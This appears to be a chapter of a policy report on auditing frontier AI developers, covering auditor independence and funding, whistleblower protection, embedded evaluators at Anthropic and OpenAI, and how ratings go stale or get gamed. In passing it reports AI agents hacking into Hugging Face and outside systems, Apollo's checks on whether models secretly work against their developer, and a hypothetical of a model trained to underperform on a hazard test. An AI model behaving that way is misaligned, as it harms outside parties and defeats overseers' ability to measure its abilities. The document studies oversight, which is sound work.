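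The company shouldn't decide alone what counts as a secret. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR could paraphrase other excerpts and didn't think the undescribed redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions. A law could let Northmere propose redactions and the agency rule on them. The agency should also keep its notes on its own encrypted devices. METR's staff wrote part of their first draft at OpenAI's offices and got it back when OpenAI sent it the next morning.

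### Staff who talk to auditors

An engineer who tells an auditor about a falsified test could lose her job, so she needs legal protection before the interview. California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so most of the two hundred engineers who can copy Tern's weights might not qualify. The law governing an agency should protect anyone who gives the agency information in good faith, including contractors and former staff.

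A company's written policy may not be enough to protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined because Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone from criticising the company. The law should make such contracts unenforceable for anything a person tells the agency.

An auditor can also arrange interviews to protect the people who speak up. If only three engineers know about the falsified test and the auditor talks to just those three, Northmere can guess who spoke. Interviewing thirty people, chosen partly at random, makes this much harder.

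For the highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewards for staff who reveal hidden computing or theft. Rewards might produce information that no log contains, but they could also attract false reports. The auditor should treat a tip as a reason to investigate and, where possible, base the finding on records that don't identify the person who gave the tip.

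## Choosing and paying the auditors

An auditor who gets a tip from one of Northmere's engineers has to decide how hard to pursue it. If Northmere chose the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year, the auditor may lose a client by investigating thoroughly. A government can avoid this conflict of interest by doing the audit itself or by changing who picks and pays the private auditor.

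| Arrangement | Skill | Independence | Speed | Security clearance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff test the model | Know the threats, but engineers can earn far more at a developer | No client to please, though politicians may interfere | Slow to hire and expand | Can run classified tests | Taxpayers or a levy |
| Licensed firm that the developer pays | Can offer market salaries | Weakest, because the developer can switch firms | Fast | Few cleared staff | The developer |
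| Private auditor assigned and paid through a common fund | Same firms as above | Stronger, unless the auditor also sells the developer other services | Fairly fast once the fund exists | Few cleared staff | A levy on all developers |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Learn its systems best | Depends on who appoints them, and they may befriend the staff | Quickest to notice a problem | See company secrets, but need clearance for state ones | Grants, the developer or the state |

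The last arrangement concerns where the auditor works, so it can overlap with the others. For example, a government inspector could have a desk at Northmere, as the SAFE draft proposes.

The June executive order relies on a classified benchmark, so a private firm would need staff with security clearances to repeat the government's hacking tests. Using an outside firm also gives attackers another target. In 2026 attackers stole an access key from METR and later probed its public systems, according to METR's *Updates*. The key was for models already available to the public, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

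### Which audits an agency should do itself

Stein and colleagues used their comparison of auditing regimes to decide which audits a public body should keep. They count an audit as critical if it has the features that lead public bodies to get involved in other regimes, such as uncertain risks and sensitive information. For less critical audits, they choose the kind of auditor by asking who already has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently.

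For advanced AI, they propose that public bodies take a direct part in the most dangerous model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private auditors could check a company's governance and security and run tests that use only the model's answers. At Northmere, the agency's staff would attack the practice hospital with Tern's safeguards off, while a private firm checked whether managers had followed the launch procedure.

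They would let a developer choose its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standard. Neither condition holds for most frontier AI risks, so their reasoning is an argument against the second arrangement in the table.

Their advice on security audits is harder to accept. They acknowledge that these audits involve sensitive information, which by their own reasoning favours a public auditor, but they would still use private firms because many already have experience in other industries. A report on how to copy Tern's weights would be almost as valuable to a thief as the weights themselves. The agency could let private firms check routine controls and have its own staff run the tests that try to steal the weights.

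The comparison also relies on rough measures. Stein and colleagues judged the uncertainty of an industry's risks partly by the length of its international standards, and public concern by the number of Google News results. These measures are precise enough to distinguish aviation from radio equipment, but not to decide close cases.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence about who should pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has made its most polluting plants hire an outside firm to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants.

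The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each of two regions for a new system with four changes. They assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how well its readings matched the rechecks.

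Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because very low readings would have attracted more attention. The new system cut false reports by 80 percent, to about 6 percent of audits. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

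Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to lose when auditors reported honestly.

Some auditors in Gujarat had evidently stopped taking measurements, even though the state already had rules that legislators might hope would be enough for AI audits. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Plants could still buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200, which was less than it cost to take the measurements.

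### A market with eight clients

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. They introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Other evidence from the second year, however, suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. The separate effects matter for AI because some of the changes would be much easier to copy than others.

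Random assignment is the hardest to copy. Suppose only four firms can audit frontier developers, and the law bars a firm from auditing any company it has recently advised. If two of the four have advised one developer, Northmere, its auditor must be drawn from the other two. Northmere could then rule out one of those by hiring it as a consultant, leaving only the other. To prevent this, the agency would have to assign auditors several years ahead and forbid them to take other work from the companies they are assigned.

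A common fund works with any number of companies. If eight audits cost $3 million each, the fund needs $24 million a year. A developer with half the industry's revenue might pay $12 million of that and still have no say in who audits it.

For some kinds of evidence, rechecks should work at least as well as they did in Gujarat. The agency can repeat the same test on the same saved version of Tern, whereas a factory's emissions change from week to week. The agency should recheck a fifth of the results in every audit, because rechecking a fifth of the audits would cover only one or two companies a year. If an auditor falsified 10 results and each had a one in five chance of being rechecked, the agency would catch at least one about 89 percent of the time.

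However, many of an AI auditor's conclusions are judgments that can't be checked against a measurement. An auditor who wants to please Northmere can spend less time on elicitation or call a weak safeguard "adequate" without inventing a score, and a second team that disagreed could not prove that the first was dishonest. The agency could still compare how often each audit firm's judgments are milder than those of the agency's own staff.

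Honest audits also need consequences to change what companies do. Gujarat's regulator, for example, could close a plant. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Developers will choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system.

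### Public and private budgets

Government testers have fairly modest resources. In 2025 the UK's AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees, but they included lawyers and economists and worked on the whole AI Act. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the body that became CAISI. Stein and colleagues suggested hundreds of employees for auditing alone, and even the EU office was at the bottom of that range.

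METR's money comes from donors. In the six months to August 2026 it raised around $71 million in commitments, about four times the roughly $17 million described in its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's *Why donate?* says it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated forum post by METR's founder, described a looser rule that allowed gifts from individual staff but excluded senior decision-makers.

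Donations make METR less dependent on the companies' money, but it still needs their cooperation. According to the founder's post, developers give METR free use of their models, and several continue to do so between evaluations. A developer that disliked METR's last report could decline to renew that access.

Other evaluators do take payment. According to the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates assessors with funding or subsidised computing and doesn't tie the payment to favourable results. This is a sensible minimum, but auditors may still have a reason to please the developer if they want another contract.

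### Anthropic's evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to evaluate models and test safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

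Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among its requirements, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially.

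Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the people who handle a big client can depend on it even when their firm doesn't. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Although this was well under 1 percent of Andersen's revenue, Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts.

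The October agreement with METR is much stronger. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content.

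Most evaluators will start in Anthropic's first tier of access, which covers narrow investigations and requires Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August risk report. An evaluator who hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason to please Anthropic, so the agency should decide who moves up.

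Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He still prefers six people to none, and wants their number to grow as the models become more capable.

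### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are narrower than Altman's promise.

| Assessor | Task | Notable terms |
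|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer visit planned for early 2027 |
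| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These investigations are useful, and OpenAI allowed them voluntarily. But as thezvi notes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which would be one of an agency's first jobs. Goodfire's work also resembles consulting more than auditing, because its main readers are the people whose models it studies.

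The rules on talking to staff are the most worrying. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. The assessors also have no access to staff messages on Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

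Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule keeps rumours out of reports. But if an engineer mentioned a falsified test, Apollo would need a document to prove it, and the messages that might contain the proof are off limits. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

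Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has too much control over its assessors for their investigation to be independent. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so the magazine also has a conflict of interest, but its criticism rests largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published. Around the same time, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In such a case, the court can order OpenAI to produce messages that its assessors can't read.

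As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Another proposal would stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but with so few qualified evaluators it would also make companies harder to compare.

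### The October dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

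OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers described in their open letter. It hasn't published the evidence. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but outsiders had very little evidence. The researchers may have been inconvenient critics and also have broken a confidentiality rule.

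The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, although METR got less than it had asked for.

Whoever is right, an engineer at OpenAI now has good reason to hesitate before answering an auditor's question. A law could reduce this fear by requiring a written list of what a company's contact person may share with auditors. If the company fired that person, it would have to show the agency which rule the person broke. This would also protect a company that had a good reason for the firing, because the agency could confirm it.

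### Captured agencies and competing verifiers

A public agency can also lose its independence, although people who distrust private auditors often want the government to do the work. The June export controls on Anthropic showed how an administration can restrict a company without publishing a standard. Industry can also gain influence over an agency. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Fees from drug companies pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews, and the companies negotiate with the agency every five years over how quickly it must work. An AI agency could face the same pressure if its auditing were funded by a mix of public money and industry fees, as Stein and colleagues recommend.

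Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would take away the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve those outcomes. Private regulators could hire engineers whom a government can't afford, and no single official could favour or punish a developer.

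Developers may prefer whichever verifier asks the least of them, as Gujarat's plants did. Supporters rely on the government to tell an efficient verifier from a lax one, but a verifier's accident record would be a poor guide. Suppose a lax verifier has four clients, each with a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe every year. The chance that none has one in ten years is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent. The government would therefore have to examine the verifier's work, and it would need skilled staff of its own to do so even if private firms did most of the audits.

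An agency with forty technical staff could therefore run the most dangerous tests itself, assign the rest to private auditors paid from a common fund, and recheck a fifth of the auditors' results. This would cost more than relying on agency staff or private auditors alone. For the biggest decisions, the agency could have a private team score the model separately and publish both scores. If officials who disliked Northmere gave Tern a 4 for harm and the private team gave it a 2, the officials would have to explain the difference to a court.

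## Keeping ratings current and hard to game

By the time a court heard that dispute, Northmere might have replaced Tern. The marks would still be right for the version the agency tested, but hospitals and power companies would be using a different one.

A rating can also go out of date while the weights stay the same. Northmere could connect Tern to better hacking tools or let it work on a problem for a week instead of a day, and a customer could give it administrator passwords.

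Meanwhile, Northmere's researchers could be using Tern's successor long before its release. The Indian Express reported that METR traced the recent acceleration at Anthropic to three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. An auditor who visited in June 2026 and returned a year later would first have seen them about 8 to 11 months after they finished training.

Ratings of companies also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the top score for its safety plan, but they scored the May 2025 version, which the company replaced in February 2026.

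### How far a rating falls behind

If time horizons double at a steady rate, the growth between two audits is

growth = 2^(months between audits / months to double)

If horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 8 between yearly audits, about 2.8 between half-yearly audits and 1.7 between quarterly audits. If they double every seven months, they grow by a factor of 3.3 between yearly audits. This growth applies to the best model a developer has at the time, since Tern's own weights don't improve with age.

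The agency can use the formula to set its safety buffer. In the earlier example, an autonomy mark of 3 began at 40 hours. For the agency to be fairly sure that a developer will stay below 40 hours until the next audit, the developer's best model should now be below 40/8 = 5 hours if audits are yearly, or about 14 hours if they are half-yearly. Northmere's best model, Tern, is at 8 hours, so the agency could rely on Northmere's autonomy mark of 2 for six months but not for a year.

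If the audit itself takes three months, its earliest evidence will be 15 months old just before the next yearly report comes out. Horizons could be more than 13 times as long by then.

Auditing more often may make each audit less thorough. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. In its own review, Anthropic found that some of the earlier tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. An agency would also run out of staff, since inspecting eight developers twice a year would use all sixteen full inspections it can carry out annually.

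### Audits triggered by events

A developer can't avoid a calendar audit by keeping quiet about a new model. An audit triggered by an event can come much sooner, but only if somebody notices the event and reports it. The agency should therefore use both, with triggers such as these:

| Event | What the agency should rate again |
|---|---|
| A new model, before the company's own staff use it | All three marks |
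| Further training, better tools or much longer running time | The marks that the change could raise |
| Wider permissions in a dangerous use, such as a control room | That use |
| A published way around a safeguard | The residual tier |
| Stolen weights or a serious incident | The company, and any model involved |

Anthropic's 2024 policy used a measurable trigger, which was a fourfold increase in "effective compute". This measure counts better training methods as well as more computing. The company's current triggers rely more on judgment. Besides its regular risk reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis, starting when it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks. A slow determination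 therefore delays the analysis, even if staff are already using the model.

That delay is a real possibility. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged it did not always notice promptly when its progress accelerated, and might miss an acceleration again. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks earlier, before they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

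An agency should prefer review triggers that it can find in a log, such as the start of a training run or the first internal use. It should also measure changes from the last full audit. Suppose a 25 percent rise in Tern's time horizon triggers a review. If the agency compared each update only with the previous one, Northmere could make ten updates that each raise the horizon by 10 percent, reaching 2.6 times the original without triggering a review. If the agency measured from the last audit, the third update would trigger one.

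Most triggers should lead only to the short tests suggested earlier, with a full inspection if those can't rule out a higher mark.

### Ways to game a rating

Northmere could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The model would be almost as capable as one just over it, so the agency needs the power to apply the Act to models below the threshold.

A developer could also split a dangerous ability between two products. One model might be able to find software flaws but not plan an attack, while another can plan long tasks but knows little about hacking. Each might get a 2 for harm, even though a customer who connected them would have a system that deserved a 3. The agency should test the models together if people are likely to use them together.

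Training towards the test is harder to detect. Northmere could train Tern to fail on the agency's practice hospital network while leaving most of its hacking ability intact. To check for this, the agency could build a second network of similar difficulty that no developer has seen. Suppose Tern locked the records in 1 of 20 attempts on the old network and 11 of 20 on the new one. If it were equally likely to succeed on both, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about 1 in 800 comparisons.

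### Banks at year-end

Researchers have measured gaming most closely in banking. Every year the Basel Committee, which sets global standards for bank supervision, scores large banks on how much their failure would damage the world's financial system. According to the European Central Bank, the score uses fourteen indicators in five categories, and the Committee sorts the most important banks into five buckets that each cover an equal range of scores. Banks in higher buckets must hold more capital to absorb losses.

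The five categories are size, links with other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. Each counts for 20 percent of the score. Size has only one indicator, which gets the full 20 percent, while each of the three complexity indicators, such as the amount of privately traded derivatives, gets about 6.7 percent.

For each indicator, a bank gets 100 points for every 1 percent it holds of the total across the banks in the sample, multiplied by the indicator's weight. Suppose a bank has 235 points in all, just above the 230 where the second bucket begins, and holds 4.5 percent of the sample's derivatives. Derivatives have a weight of one-fifteenth, so they contribute 450/15 = 30 points. If the bank cuts its derivatives by a fifth at the end of December, they contribute about 24 points and its total falls to 229. Its extra capital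 requirement drops from 1.5 to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and it can rebuild the positions in January.

Real banks do something similar. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end. Banks that had more to gain or could adjust their balance sheets more easily made larger cuts. *Is window dressing by banks systemically important* reports that some EU banks lowered their capital requirements this way or stayed off the list of systemically important banks. Without this window dressing, up to 13 EU banks would have faced closer supervision and higher requirements, according to a news report by Huw Jones.

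A year-end drop doesn't by itself prove gaming, because financial markets are seasonal. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) looked for evidence of the cause. The Basel Committee's research attributed about half of the year-end drops to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*.

The committee proposed replacing year-end figures with averages. It asked for views on daily, month-end and quarter-end averaging and preferred daily, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. If the bank in the example cut its derivatives for only ten days, its score would fall by less than 0.2 points under daily averaging, compared with almost 6 under year-end figures.

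Northmere could do the same with anything it can change for a week, for example by withdrawing its agents' passwords before an inspection or pausing the experiments that Tern designs. The agency should therefore use logs from the whole period between audits. A model's abilities are harder to reduce for a week, so the bank evidence is less relevant to the mark for harm than to ratings of permissions and companies.

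Another weakness of the bank score is that it measures shares, so it would stay the same if every bank doubled in size. An AI agency should avoid grading developers against one another, because the whole industry could become more dangerous without anyone's grade getting worse.

### When the threshold moves

A rating can also improve because the scale changes. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research. At the time, that threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals.

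Two weeks later, Anthropic published a rewritten policy without that threshold. The new policy kept only a higher threshold, for AI that could fit two years of progress into one, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks at an acceptable level.

Anthropic argued that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company alone would find it very hard, perhaps impossible, to meet the higher safety levels. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the strongest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". It also argued that pausing while less careful developers continued might make the world less safe.

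thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw the change as a broken commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the same day as the new policy, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in the old text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. Williams and Freund accept this but say that many people read the promise as binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. On balance, they still prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep, and they note that the company did not weaken its existing safeguards.

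Anthropic's reasons may all be sound, but outsiders can't tell how much the model's closeness to the old threshold influenced the decision. The company was deciding both where the threshold should be and whether its own model had crossed it.

Strict consequences also discourage a company from admitting that it has crossed a threshold, which was another of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the new research threshold, which no longer implied a pause. This single case is consistent with the argument. An agency could attach strict consequences to a threshold without the same temptation to overlook a crossing, because it wouldn't lose sales by enforcing them.

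Since February, Anthropic has revised the research threshold twice more. The July revision clarified how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while other sources of progress slow down. Suppose a company used to gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and now gains 16 but would gain only 8 without AI. AI has doubled its pace, but the company is hardly moving faster than before, so it doesn't meet the threshold under the July wording. That is a reasonable choice if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but the same company would meet the threshold if the test compared its progress with and without AI.

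### Who may change it

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list what changed.

This is better than what some other developers do. Stelling and colleagues found that developers had weakened commitments without a change log or a clear justification. xAI's draft safety plan contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

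Anthropic also has a separate document for meeting its legal duties. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, calls this document weaker than the main policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal use. If he is right, a state that enforces only the legal document can't hold Anthropic to its promises about the models its researchers use.

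An agency should publish any proposed change to its rating criteria with its reasons, take comments, and leave the decision to officials who aren't handling a case that depends on it. For the first year after a change, it could rate every model under both the old and new wording. If a model fell from Tier 3 to Tier 2 under the new wording alone, everyone could see that the wording caused the drop. The agency should be able to tighten a threshold quickly in an emergency, but loosening one can wait for the full procedure.

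Thresholds sometimes need loosening. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating an early level of self-replication ability as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it concluded the level didn't justify them. It made the level a checkpoint for further testing instead. If Congress had written the original threshold into a statute, correcting it could have taken years.

### Testing whether the scale works

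The simplest test is to have two teams rate the same models without seeing each other's results. Suppose each team puts 12 of 60 models in the top two tiers and the rest in the bottom two, and they agree on 48. That is 80 percent agreement, but teams that assigned the same numbers at random would agree 68 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

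A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, of the 18 models that at least one team placed in the top two tiers, both teams placed only 6 there. The agency would need better anchors before it could defend those ratings.

Even specialists can disagree about whether a developer has crossed a threshold that includes a number. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR said Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its research threshold, according to thezvi. At about the same time, Anthropic said it had not identified any of its current models as exceeding the threshold, according to UA.News.

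The agency should also check whether small changes in scoring would move any developer to a different tier. Stelling and colleagues weighted four areas equally, and Anthropic scored 34 percent to OpenAI's 33. If governance counted for 15 percent instead of 25, with the other three areas sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would lead by about 33.0 to 32.3, so the order of the top two means little. Both would still be well above the median, and a scale with a few broad tiers would probably put them in the same one.

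### Do higher tiers have more incidents?

The most important test is whether systems in higher tiers go on to cause more harm. Incidents in 2026 involving the two companies with the best scores for their safety plans provide a little evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, according to thezvi.

Both companies have some of the most capable models, run demanding hacking tests and disclose some of what goes wrong, so their incidents don't show that good safety plans cause incidents. A scale based on hazard would probably have put both companies near the top, but that wouldn't confirm the scale, because anyone can choose one that fits incidents that have already happened. A fair test needs ratings fixed beforehand.

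Testing whether the tiers predict incidents also requires more developers than exist. Suppose the agency puts four of eight developers in a high tier and four in a low one, and two have a serious incident over the next year. If both are in the high tier, the scale appears to have worked, but this would happen by chance 21 percent of the time. If three developers have incidents and all are in the high tier, the figure is 7 percent. It falls to 1.4 percent only if all four high-tier developers have an incident and no low-tier developer does.

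Assigning tiers distorts incident counts. Inspectors look harder at the high tier, so they find more incidents there. But the high tier's stricter safeguards should prevent some incidents. If they worked very well, the high tier might have no more incidents than the low one, and the scale would look useless.

Comparing incident rates instead of totals would help. If Northmere reports 12 incidents in 6 million hours of agents' work and a rival reports 3 in 1 million, Northmere has four times as many incidents but a lower rate, 2 per million hours against 3. To compare rates, the agency needs every developer to report incidents and hours in the same way. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but says California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

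If the agency used the same tests at every developer, it would get more data from the smaller failures it counts to compare safeguards. Within a year it might have thousands of results from eight companies. These could show whether the tiers predict everyday failures, but the agency would still have to find out whether the companies that have everyday failures most often are also the most likely to have a catastrophic one.
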